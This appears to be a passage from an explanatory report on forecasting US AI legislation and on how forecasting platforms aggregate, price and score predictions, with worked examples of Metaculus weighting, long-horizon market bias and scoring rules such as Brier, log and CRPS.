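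The forecast of 1% comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the last of several successive platforms meant to inform government. The first was Foretell, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which then became INFER. The archive gives 1% as the final crowd forecast for the initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*. Congress had almost no time left by then, so it is more impressive that the crowd was already at 1% in mid-July, as the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows. The scores on members' pages are relative to other participants, so they don't show how accurate the crowd was.

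Metaculus forecasters started much higher on a similar question. In January 2025, the forecast for *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* was 65%, with only 25 forecasters. By September it had dropped to 5%. In between, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The low September figure suggests that forecasters didn't think this law counted. RAND had excluded the act from its question in advance, on the grounds that it covers the publication of content and not AI systems or their development.

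Four cases are too few to test calibration, and both California bills depended on the same governor. The cases are more useful for finding particular errors, such as the 6% forecast for an outcome with no recent precedent.

### When an executive order counts as a law

The blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX) runs a yearly forecasting contest with Metaculus. One question for 2026 is whether the United States will enact "an AI safety federal statute or executive order". A president can sign an executive order without Congress, so the question could resolve Yes much faster than if only a statute counted. But the criteria, which Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* reproduces, are narrower than the headline. The statute or order must impose a new requirement on a private AI developer or deployer, intended to prevent material harm. The requirement must also apply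 because of a model's general capability, not because of a particular use or audience. Rules about privacy, copyright or federal purchasing don't count.

An order would therefore count if it made companies test their most capable models before release, but not if it invited them to submit models voluntarily or set conditions only for models the government buys. An order that told an agency to write a testing rule, which the agency then finished in 2027, is a less clear case. The order would meet the deadline, but it might not have "introduced" a requirement on anyone.

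In May 2026, Manifold's price rose about 12 points, to 31%, on news that the White House was studying an order to vet new models. One automated account switched its bet from No to Yes, citing both this news and progress on the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbot disclosures and age checks. The criteria probably exclude that bill because it concerns a specific application and audience. By July, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was at 21% with 820 forecasters. The page listed a "watered down" order among the reasons for a lower forecast. Among the reasons for a higher one was a report that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger a model's release, although the report described a request rather than a requirement.

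Polymarket's version counts only a bill signed into law and has its own list of qualifying provisions. ClearMarket, a site that compares prediction markets, showed it at 9% in June. The 12-point gap between that and Metaculus gives a rough idea of how much the executive route added to the Metaculus forecast, though the crowds, dates and provisions also differed. The content of a law can affect its probability as much as the route does. At one point, Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* showed restrictions on deepfakes at 43% and restrictions on models above a certain size at 13%.

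Wording caused more trouble during the fight over the moratorium, because senators kept changing the text. By the end of June 2025 they had cut the ban from ten years to five and applied it only to states that accepted money from a new $500 million fund. This version would have resolved Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) Yes, because a moratorium counted whatever its length and even if it was tied to federal funding. On Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025), the creator had to rule several times on how severe a penalty amounts to a ban, and eventually decided that losing $500 million per state was too little and that $40 billion might be enough. The same version would therefore probably have resolved this market No.

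A later Manifold market, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025), defines preemption as a federal law that overrides state laws, even narrowly. In November 2025, the creator ruled that an executive order does not count. On December 11, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. State of AI notes that it directs the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and doesn't try to nullify them directly. Traders who had read the ruling knew that the order wouldn't resolve the market, though it might still affect the chance of a statute. The price was 38% in November and 24% in March 2026, but only about a dozen people had traded.

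### Forecasts that affect decisions and traders who know them in advance

Publishing a forecast can change a bill's chance of passing, whereas it can't change whether a proof is valid. If the forecast is that the bill will probably pass, its opponents may lobby harder. Suppose that a bill would have an 80% chance of being signed if nobody published a forecast, and that every 10 points of published probability lead to enough lobbying to cut the real chance by 5 points. A published forecast of 80% would then reduce the real chance to 40%. The only accurate forecast would be about 53%, because publishing it would lower the real chance by about 27 points, to 53%. A high forecast can also raise a bill's chances, if legislators prefer to join the side that looks likely to win.

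Researchers call forecasts that affect their own outcomes performative predictions. Gwern's *‘forecasting’ directory* lists a 2023 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues on how to reward honesty in such predictions. A forecast's effect on a bill is hard to detect because nobody can observe what would have happened to the bill without the forecast. Such effects may become more common as more people see the odds. CNN and Fox News now include Kalshi's probabilities in their election coverage, according to KQED's *What Can Prediction Markets Tell Us About the California Governor’s Race?*.

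Forecasters can affect some outcomes directly. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) concerned the crowd's own forecast on whether the government would require safety checks for AI models by January 2029. Anyone who had answered Yes could make that outcome more likely by entering a high probability on the original question. The crowd's forecast is a median, which limits one person's influence, but any rise above 35% would have been enough. The August question resolved No.

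Insiders raise a different problem, because they may know a decision before it is public. A trader commented on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* that someone close to Newsom had leaked the veto to the *Wall Street Journal*. Anyone who knew before the newspaper did could have bought No on Polymarket, where trading on the bill totaled $554,000. Such trades make the price more accurate in the last hours, when accuracy is least useful, but may make it less accurate earlier, because other traders have less reason to research a bill if they expect to lose money to insiders. An official who can delay a signature past a deadline could also profit by doing so.

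In March 2026 two senators announced a bill that threatened the prediction market industry. Sweet (2026) reported in *Kalshi and Polymarket rush to update their policies* that the two companies then hurried to add new rules and surveillance tools. Axios' *New Senate bill would ban prediction markets on sports, politics and military* (2026) described a broader bill that Senator Jeff Merkley prepared that same week. If Congress passed such a ban, forecasts of AI laws would have to come mainly from platforms without real-money trading, such as Metaculus and Manifold. An insider could still compete for a cash prize in a Metaculus tournament, but could not stake money on a decision.

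## How separate forecasts become one number, and who keeps it current

Metaculus uses a formula to combine its users' probabilities. On Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi, the combined figure is a price set by trading. Both methods depend on people returning to a question when something changes, but most people have little reason to return to a question about AI in 2036.

### A median that favours recent forecasts

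Metaculus keeps only each forecaster's latest entry and numbers the entries from oldest to newest. Entry number *n* gets a weight of e^√n, where e is about 2.718, so the three oldest entries have weights of 2.7, 4.1 and 5.7. Metaculus then sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and adds up their weights until the running total passes half of the combined weight. The forecast at that point is the weighted median, which becomes the community prediction.

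Suppose that by the end of February 2028, five people have answered the earlier hypothetical question of whether an AI-translated novel will reach the longlist of the Lisbon Translation Prize before January 2030. Each person's forecast stands until they change it.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | January 2027 | 10% | 2.7 | 9% |
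| Boris | April 2027 | 15% | 4.1 | 14% |
| Chiara | August 2027 | 12% | 5.7 | 19% |
| Dan | November 2027 | 20% | 7.4 | 25% |
| Emi | February 2028 | 18% | 9.4 | 32% |

The three lowest forecasts together have 43% of the weight. Including Emi's forecast of 18% brings the total weight past half, so the community prediction is 18%. The unweighted median would be 15%.

In early May the prize committee announces that it will accept machine translations, and Emi goes up to 55%. The community prediction moves only from 18% to 20%, because the other four still have two thirds of the weight. A week later Dan goes up to 60% and becomes the most recent forecaster. Dan and Emi now have 57% of the weight, and the community prediction jumps to 55%. Anyone who looked between the two updates might have concluded that forecasters thought the news unimportant, when only one of the five had reacted. An ordinary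 median would have stayed at 15% until a third person updated.

In a crowd of 100, the newest 12 or so forecasts have half the weight, and in a crowd of 1,000, the newest 42 or so do. On a popular question, 42 people may update their forecasts within hours of a major announcement. If one of 100 forecasters updates each week, the community prediction takes about three months to catch up.

The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not on their age. If everyone abandoned the Lisbon question after February 2028, Emi's forecast would still have the largest weight in December 2029. Old forecasts can become wrong without any news, because less time remains for the event to happen. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance of happening within three years, and thinks that each year it is equally likely to happen if it hasn't already. After two years without the event, their forecast should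 be down to about 11%.

By default, Metaculus now withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it, and it sends a reminder first. Users can change the percentage. On the Lisbon question, 10% is about 110 days, so by early May 2028 only Emi's forecast would have been left. The community prediction would have changed immediately in response to the news, but it would have been one person's opinion. On a ten-year question, a forecast can remain for a year before it expires.

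Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced a button that lets forecasters keep a forecast current by entering the same number again if they still stand by it. If someone clicks it without reconsidering the question, their old forecast gets a new date and the largest weight in the combined forecast.

Contest rules can also produce stale forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), the rankings and the $10,000 in prizes depended only on the forecasts standing on January 17. Later updates count only towards Metaculus's own leaderboards. The contest included the question about an AI safety statute or executive order, so someone who entered only for the prize had no reason to follow the White House's plans in May.

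### Track records and extremising

The choice of average matters most when forecasters disagree. Suppose three people say 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 20% and the median is 10%. A third option is to convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), take the geometric mean of the odds and convert the result back to a probability, which gives about 9%. But the weights seem to matter more than the type of average. In a comparison using about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, weighting people by past accuracy did best, followed by weighting by recency and then no weighting.

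Weighting forecasters by past accuracy helps if their skill lasts and carries over to the new question. The weights can only be based on questions that have already resolved, so for a forecast about 2036 they mostly reflect skill at shorter-range forecasts. Good forecasters also forget to update their forecasts. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* compared the community prediction on Metaculus with the combined forecasts of small groups chosen for their past performance there. The small groups generally did worse than the whole crowd. This doesn't show that skill is useless, since a few excellent forecasters can lose to an average crowd if their forecasts are months older.

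Extremising means pushing a combined forecast away from 50%. It can help when forecasters have different evidence, because the average of their forecasts is then too cautious. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each then forecasts 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, and their average is also 75%. Someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get 9 to 1, or 90%.

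A common way to extremise a forecast is to raise the odds to a power. A power of 2 turns 3 to 1 (75%) into 9 to 1 (90%), which is right for the two people above. If they had both read the same article, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and 75% would already be correct. Real crowds fall between these two cases. Forecasters on AI questions often read the same company announcements and can see one another's comments, so their combined forecast needs less extremising.

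The harm is greatest if the crowd is already overconfident. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 turns 80% into 89%. If events that the crowd puts at 80% happen 90% of the time, this cuts the error from 10 points to 1. If they happen 65% of the time, it increases the error from 15 points to 24.

Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020, so extremising would have improved their forecasts, but afterwards they were much closer to calibrated. The old Metaculus prediction, which combined performance weights with extremising, beat the community prediction on yes-or-no AI questions up to 2023 but not on numeric and date questions. Metaculus staff explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the numeric and date questions where it did worst, and that extremising made the overconfidence worse.

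Unless past forecasts were perfectly calibrated, there is always a power that would have improved them. A fairer test is to choose the power from earlier questions and apply it to later ones. One analyst did this on Metaculus data, refitting the power to the previous 100 questions each time. Over about 200 questions, the result was almost the same as without extremising. Such corrections can work better on AI forecasters, whose errors may be more regular. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a correction fitted to AI forecasters' earlier forecasts significantly improved their accuracy.

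### How a market price forms

On an exchange, traders post offers to buy or sell at stated prices. A new trader who thinks the event has a 50% chance buys the cheapest Yes shares first and stops when the next one costs 50 cents or the money runs out. Manifold first matches a trade against other users' offers and fills the rest through an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. So a Manifold market has a price even if nobody has traded on it for a year.

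*Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) notes that a market can be efficient even if some traders are irrational, as long as rational traders make the marginal trade, which is the one that sets the price.

Even then, the price need not equal the typical trader's belief. When Yes costs 80 cents, No costs 20. If everyone has the same budget and spends all of it, the market balances only when there are four buyers of Yes for every buyer of No. That means 80% of traders must think the chance is above 80%, so the median belief is higher than the price. The price is therefore closer to 50% than the median belief is, even if the contract pays out tomorrow.

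### A ten-year contract

The longer traders must wait for a payout, the further the price can be from the true probability. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if an event happens, the true chance is 90%, and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere. The average payout of 90 cents is worth 0.90/1.05¹⁰, or about 55 cents, today, so buying Yes makes sense only below that price. A No share has a 10% chance of paying $1, which is worth about 6 cents today, so buying No makes sense only when Yes trades above about 94 cents. If Yes trades at 60 cents, nobody gains by correcting the price, even if every trader knows the chance is 90%.

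| Years until the contract pays | Buying Yes pays if Yes costs less than | Buying No pays if Yes costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 cents | 90 cents |
| 3 | 78 cents | 91 cents |
| 5 | 71 cents | 92 cents |
| 10 | 55 cents | 94 cents |

For an unlikely event, the range is reversed. If the true chance is 10%, a ten-year contract can trade anywhere from 6 to 45 cents without anyone having a reason to correct the price. A reader who takes a price of 45 cents as a 45% chance of some AI disaster could be overestimating the chance by a factor of more than four.

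A price can stay anywhere within these ranges, but Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out which way it tends to move. In their model, β is the factor by which traders require their money to grow over the life of the contract, about 1.63 in the ten-year example. Someone who believes the chance is *q* buys Yes at price *p* only if *q* is above β*p*, and No only if 1 − *q* is above β(1 − *p*). With β at 1.1 and Yes at 80 cents, a buyer of Yes must believe the chance is above 88%, while a buyer of No must believe it is below 78%. When Yes is above 50 cents, the wait therefore deters more buyers of Yes than of No, and the price falls. Below 50 cents, the opposite happens and the price rises. This holds for most plausible spreads of opinion, and simulations with 10,000 traders gave the same pattern whether or not the traders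 disliked risk.

The model assumes that traders hold their shares until the end, although in practice they can sell early. Someone might buy at 60 cents, hoping to sell at 80 next year. But the next buyer faces nearly the same wait, so this plan works only if news arrives or other traders become more patient.

Page and Clemen tested the prediction on more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a real-money exchange. Events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time, and events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time. In political markets, the figures were 92.8% and 10.9%. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained. They also accounted for the dependence between outcomes in linked markets, such as those on rival candidates.

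A patient trader could have profited from the bias. Buying everything priced above 50 cents and selling everything priced below it would have returned 9.55% on average in the later half of the data. At a discount rate of 25% a year, that profit disappears.

Discounting can't fully explain the bias. Under the model, nobody should buy a one-year contract above about 95 cents if savings accounts pay 5%, yet people on Intrade did. Page and Clemen suggest that these buyers may have enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the published price. The stronger bias in political markets is also unexplained, which matters for markets on AI laws. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, describes the wider research on market calibration as broadly positive but mixed. None of the Intrade markets lasted longer than 649 days, so the size of the bias in a ten-year AI contract has to be estimated from theory.

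### Paying traders to wait

An exchange can narrow this range by paying interest on traders' stakes. If the exchange in the ten-year example paid 5% a year, the range would close and the price could settle at 90 cents. At 4%, the range would be about 80 to 91 cents, compared with 55 to 94 without interest. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* says that Kalshi and Polymarket both pay interest.

Intrade paid interest too, but only on balances above $20,000. Its long-range prices were still biased, possibly because the best traders could earn much more than bank interest by trading. Someone who makes 2% on each trade earns over 10% in five trades, but can't make those trades with money that is locked up for years.

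In January 2026, Manifold tried paying 5% annual interest on open positions but soon stopped. According to Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), users were creating fake markets to collect the interest, and the return of daily loans had made the payments less necessary.

Under a loan system, traders get part of their stake back early and repay it when the market resolves. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that loans can only reduce the cost of waiting, whereas interest can cancel it. In its example, a trader who discounts the future by 1% a day makes a fair one-week bet of 100 mana. Waiting costs the trader 6.8 mana without a loan, 6.6 under an earlier rule that returned 1% of the remaining stake each day, and 0.07 with 1% daily interest.

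A one-week bet gives loans little chance to help, however, because the trader gets back so little of the stake before the bet ends. Over a year, the same rule returns about 97% of the stake. In the ten-year example, it would narrow the range from 55–94 cents to about 88–90 cents.

The current rules help long bets less because they cap the loans. Every user can claim a free daily loan of 1% to 3% of the value of their positions, depending on membership tier. For non-paying users, total loans can't exceed their equity (the value of their portfolio minus what they owe). Loans on any single market can't exceed 5% of equity. Subscribers can borrow more at 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year, which is too expensive for a bet that takes years to pay off. Loans are also limited to markets with more than ten traders, which excludes many of the small markets that most need more trading.

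A trader who has reached the cap has to lock up mana to make another long-term bet. One trader, commenting on the January changes, argued that a total cap without interest pushes people into short-term markets. Another had found a three-year market with an expected return of more than 5% but had almost no mana left to invest.

### Who stays for ten years

Metaculus forecasters stake no money, so they lose no interest payments, but they still have to wait for their reward and spend time on the question in the meantime. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that a score is averaged over the question's whole planned lifetime. Forecasters earn zero for any time before their first forecast, after they withdraw, or between an early resolution and the planned closing date.

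Averaging scores over a question's full planned duration rewards people who start early. On one of Metaculus's scales, 50% earns 0 points and a perfect forecast earns 100. Suppose a ten-year question resolves Yes after two years. Someone who said 80% from the first day earns 68 points for two of the ten years and nothing for the other eight, an average of about 14. Someone who joined three months before the event and said 99% averages about 2.5. Such a question can resolve early only as Yes, so without the zeros after an early Yes, forecasters could gain by starting too high and lowering their forecasts later.

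The rule encourages forecasters to update, but it may also lead busy people to withdraw, because a forecast left without updates can lose points for years, while a withdrawn one scores zero. Metaculus has considered ways to score forecasts without requiring frequent updates.

People are much more willing to enter short contests. In early 2025, Metaculus (2025) counted more than 3,000 forecasters in that year's Astral Codex Ten contest and more than 17,000 registrations for one with the investment firm Bridgewater. By comparison, 185 forecasters answered Metaculus' question *When will an AI program be better than humans*, with a median date of August 2032. Metaculus then annulled the question without scoring any of them. A related set of questions, on whether AI will be resolving Metaculus questions, had 62 forecasters. The forecast was 91% for 2035 and 90% for 2040. If those years are deadlines,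 the probability for 2040 can't be lower than the one for 2035. Most likely, people updated one forecast and forgot the other.

A crowd of 62 may be large enough. Suppose each person's forecast is typically off by 20 points and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.3. The average of ten forecasts would typically be off by about 12 points, and the average of 100 by about 11. The average of a million would still be off by about 11, because averaging can't remove errors that everyone shares. The 850 or so Metaculus questions mentioned above had a median of 78 forecasters, and adding more people to a crowd that size doesn't help much.

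Studies of markets also offer little evidence that more trading means more accurate prices. Page and Clemen found that neither trade size nor total volume significantly affected calibration, although a quarter of their markets had traded no more than 858 contracts. The economist Paul Tetlock found that prices of easily traded contracts on sports and finance were no more accurate than those of other contracts, and sometimes less accurate. Both results mostly concern events at most months away, so traders still had a reason to correct a bad price.

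For a long-range AI question, the number of people who have forecast recently is more informative than the total. If 800 people forecast in the first month and only five have returned since a major model release, the community prediction mostly reflects what people thought before the release. But frequent updating doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that forecasts were less accurate on questions where they had moved more, probably because those questions were harder.

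## Scoring a forecast once the outcome is known

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The same crowd can look excellent or poor depending on the rule, which day's forecast is scored, and what the score is compared with.

### The Brier score and the log score

For a binary question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

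Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. Some researchers add the squared errors for Yes and No together, which doubles the score. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses such a scale, which runs from 0 to 2 and gives a 50% forecast a score of 0.5.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*. Their expected Brier score is

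*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²
= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

Simpler scoring rules can reward exaggeration. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believed 70% would expect an error of 0.42 by forecasting 70% but only 0.30 by forecasting 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this problem with its Brier Index, which is (1 − √average Brier score) × 100% and gives 50% to someone who always answers 50%. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described the index as strictly proper, then corrected themselves because on a single question it depends only on the plain distance. They found that the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears with ten independent questions.

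The log score is also proper. It uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = −ln(probability of the actual outcome)

Lower is again better. Metaculus leaves out the minus sign, so on its version higher is better.

Suppose Fay gives a 5% chance, and Gil a 20% chance, that a bridge designed by an AI will open to traffic by the end of 2029.

| | Fay (5%) | Gil (20%) |
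|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| Log score if it happens | 3.00 | 1.61 |
| Log score if it doesn't | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Now suppose they give the same answers to 25 such questions. If none of the events happens, Fay's average Brier score is 0.0025. If one happens, it rises to 0.0385, about fifteen times as much, but is still better than Gil's 0.064. If two happen, Fay has the better average under both rules, and if four happen, Gil does. If three happen, Fay is slightly ahead on the Brier score (0.1105 against 0.1120), but Gil is ahead on the log score (0.389 against 0.405).

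The disagreement arises because the log score penalizes confident errors more heavily. One wrong forecast can add at most 0.04 to an average Brier score over 25 questions. The log score has no such limit, and a forecast of 0% for something that happens makes the average infinite.

This matters most for unlikely events, such as AI disasters. Suppose one of 100 possible disasters happens. Someone who gave each a 1% chance averages 0.0099 on the Brier score, and someone who gave each 0.1% averages 0.0100. Their log scores differ more, at 0.056 and 0.070. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) points out that a forecast of 0% also has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance. If the true chance is 3%, a forecaster who says 0% can expect a better score than one who says 7%. The paper suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where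 overconfidence is less dangerous. Metaculus chose the log score because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences.

### Scoring a date or a quantity

For a forecast spread over many dates or numbers, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**[*y* ≤ *x*])² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the answer is *x* or lower. The second term is 1 if the actual answer *y* is *x* or lower, and 0 otherwise. So the CRPS treats every possible deadline as a separate binary question and adds up the Brier scores.

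Suppose Hana and Ivo forecast the year in which the first AI-designed bridge will open, and it opens in 2030.

| Deadline (end of year) | Hana: chance by then | Ivo: chance by then | Open by then? | Hana's squared error | Ivo's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 60% | No | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 2029 | 70% | 65% | No | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 2030 | 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2031 | 100% | 100% | Yes | 0 | 0 |

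The deadlines are a year apart, so Hana's CRPS is 0.54 years and Ivo's is 0.79 years. Someone who had been certain of 2029 would have scored one year, which is how far off they would have been.

Ivo has the better log score, 1.39 to Hana's 1.61, because Ivo gave 2030 a probability of 25% and Hana gave it 20%. The log score doesn't depend on how they spread the rest of their probability over other years. The CRPS does, so Hana gets credit for putting 50% on 2029, which was only one year off, whereas Ivo put 60% on 2028, which was two years off.

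The difference can be much larger when a narrow forecast just misses. Suppose one forecaster draws a bell curve centred six months before the event, with a standard deviation of one month, and another draws one centred a year before the event, with a standard deviation of twelve months. The narrow curve does better on the CRPS, at 5.4 months against 7.2. The wide curve does far better on the log score, at 3.9 against 18.9, because the narrow curve gave almost no probability to the actual date. Metaculus reduces such penalties by adding a low, flat layer of probability to every curve. When Metaculus staff compared its two aggregates on AI questions, the gap between them was larger on the log score than on the CRPS. The staff said this was mainly because the log score penalises overconfidence more harshly.

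Different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, although a perfect forecaster wins under any proper rule in the long run (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). An analyst who compares forecasters should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results.

Researchers disagree about whether a near miss should earn credit. In the simulations in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019), the log score ranked a perfect forecasting system above a flawed one more often than the Brier score did, and a score that rewards near misses did worst. But a match has only three possible results, and a question about a date may have thousands of possible days. A Metaculus staff member thought the log score probably adds noise on such questions, despite its theoretical appeal. When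 Metaculus surveyed its users, they were fairly evenly split, and the site kept the log score.

### Which day's forecast counts

Suppose a crowd gives an event a 10% chance for nine years and 95% in the tenth, and the event happens at the end of that year. The forecast at close has a Brier score of 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. Averaged over the ten years, the score is (9 × 0.81 + 0.0025)/10, or about 0.73, far worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% throughout.

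Anyone who used the forecast to plan five years ahead relied on the 10%, which scores 0.81. The most useful way to judge long-horizon forecasts is therefore to score the forecasts that stood at fixed times before the outcome, such as one, three and five years. Metaculus has a version of this called a spot score, which uses only the forecast at one chosen moment, by default when the site first reveals the community prediction.

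Individual forecasters can also get better scores by waiting for news before they start, because a common method averages the Brier score only from their first forecast onwards. One remedy is to fill in the group's average forecast for the days before a person started, but Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that waiting still helps because the group usually improves too. They tested alternatives on data from 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions in a four-year geopolitical tournament, and recommend a Brier score that gives later errors more weight. They reason that late errors are less excusable because forecasting gets easier as evidence arrives.

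That is a reasonable way to find people who respond well to evidence, but less suitable for testing early warnings. If the weights in the ten-year example rise steadily from 1 in the first year to 10 in the last, the crowd's average score improves from 0.73 to 0.66, even though its early forecasts are no better.

Averaging over time can even make a proper rule improper if the question may resolve early. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this fault in the rule that Good Judgment Open and related sites then used. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports *p* for those two weeks and 0% afterwards therefore expects

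0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*²

This is lowest when the forecaster gives a *p* of about 74%, even though they believe the probability is 10%. Averaging over the question's planned length, as Metaculus does, makes 10% the best answer again.

### Metaculus's baseline and peer scores

Metaculus gives forecasters two main scores, both based on the log score, and higher is better on both. The baseline score compares a forecast with one that treats all answers as equally likely. For a binary question it is

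baseline score = 100 × (log₂(probability of the actual outcome) + 1)

This is the scale on which 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast 100. The worst possible score is −897, for giving 0.1% to something that happens. For a numeric or date question, the comparison is with a flat curve across the range, and the formula becomes

baseline score = 100 × (ln(height of the forecast curve at the outcome) − ln(height of the flat curve)) / 2

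Metaculus chose the 2 so that average scores on the two kinds of question would be roughly equal.

The peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It is 100 times the average of ln(*p*) − ln(*pᵢ*) over the other forecasters, where *p* is the forecaster's probability for the actual outcome and *pᵢ* is another forecaster's. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero. If Jo joins Fay and Gil and gives the bridge an 80% chance, their peer scores are as follows.

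| Forecaster | Forecast | Baseline if Yes | Peer if Yes | Baseline if No | Peer if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 5% | −332 | −208 | +93 | +86 |
| Gil | 20% | −132 | 0 | +68 | +61 |
| Jo | 80% | +68 | +208 | −132 | −147 |

If the bridge opens, Gil gets a peer score of 0 despite having called the opening unlikely, because Fay did much worse and Jo much better. A peer score can't show whether a forecast was accurate enough to act on. Metaculus also expects the community prediction to have a positive peer score, because a median scores better than most of the forecasters whose predictions it combines. A positive peer score is therefore weak evidence that the crowd knows much about AI.

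When Metaculus first tried ranking users by their average peer score, the winners were people who had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. It then tried a minimum of 30 questions, but the top places went to people who had answered barely more than 30. Now, if someone has answered fewer than 40 questions, Metaculus averages their scores as if they had answered 40, counting each missing one as 0.

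A proper score doesn't guarantee honest forecasts if forecasters are rewarded for finishing near the top. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five numeric questions, in which a forecaster who knew the true probabilities competed against 30 others. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when forecasting honestly, and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of the forecasts. Metaculus divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score. It describes this as "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions, but a tournament on AI chips may have few.

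### Easy and hard questions

The proof that the Brier score is proper also shows why raw scores on different questions can't be compared. A forecaster who knows the true chance *q* of every event expects a score of *q*(1 − *q*). That is 0.25 on fair coin flips, the same as for someone who knows nothing, and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. Someone who wrongly gave the 5% events a 20% chance would expect 0.07, which looks far better than the perfect forecaster's 0.25 on coin flips.

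The average Brier score can be split into three parts to show where it comes from:

average Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of events that happened. Discrimination measures how much that share varied between events given different forecasts, and miscalibration measures how far each forecast was from the share of its events that happened. In the earlier example of 80 new models, 24 of which topped a leaderboard, uncertainty was 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The forecaster who always said 30% had no discrimination and no miscalibration, and so scored 0.21. The one who separated likely from unlikely successes had a discrimination of 0.12 and scored 0.09.

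Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average by avoiding hard ones. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose true chance lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that chance exactly. Many of the most useful questions about AI fall in that range.

Peer scores partly correct for difficulty, since they compare forecasters on the same question. But a forecaster who is compared with experts will get a lower peer score than one who makes equally good forecasts among beginners.

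Another approach is to estimate each question's difficulty and subtract it from the forecaster's score. ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with people, does this because its participants answer different questions. For questions taken from prediction markets, it uses the Brier score of the market price as the difficulty. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger say in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that this allows a fair comparison even between forecasters who have no questions in common, but MacKay (2025) says in *Who has the best probabilities?* that no fair comparison is possible across tournaments with different events.

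The evidence suggests that such adjustments help but don't remove the problem. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested several scores in simulations where it knew the true ranking of forecasters. The difficulty-adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with that ranking, compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. But Dominus also found that when the market's Brier score is 0.10 worse on one question than on another, the average forecaster's is only about 0.07 worse. Subtracting the full 0.10 therefore favours people who happened to get harder questions. To put the result on a familiar scale, ForecastBench then adds back the average difficulty of all its questions, which changes as more of them resolve. This caused the superforecasters' published score on market questions to fall by 4.7 points in four months,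 although their forecasts were two years old and hadn't changed.

### Choosing a baseline

A skill score shows how much of a baseline's error a forecast removes:

skill = 1 − (forecast's score ÷ baseline's score)

This works for scores such as the Brier score and CRPS, where a perfect forecast gets 0. A skill of 1 means the forecast was perfect, 0 means it matched the baseline, and a negative value means it was worse than the baseline.

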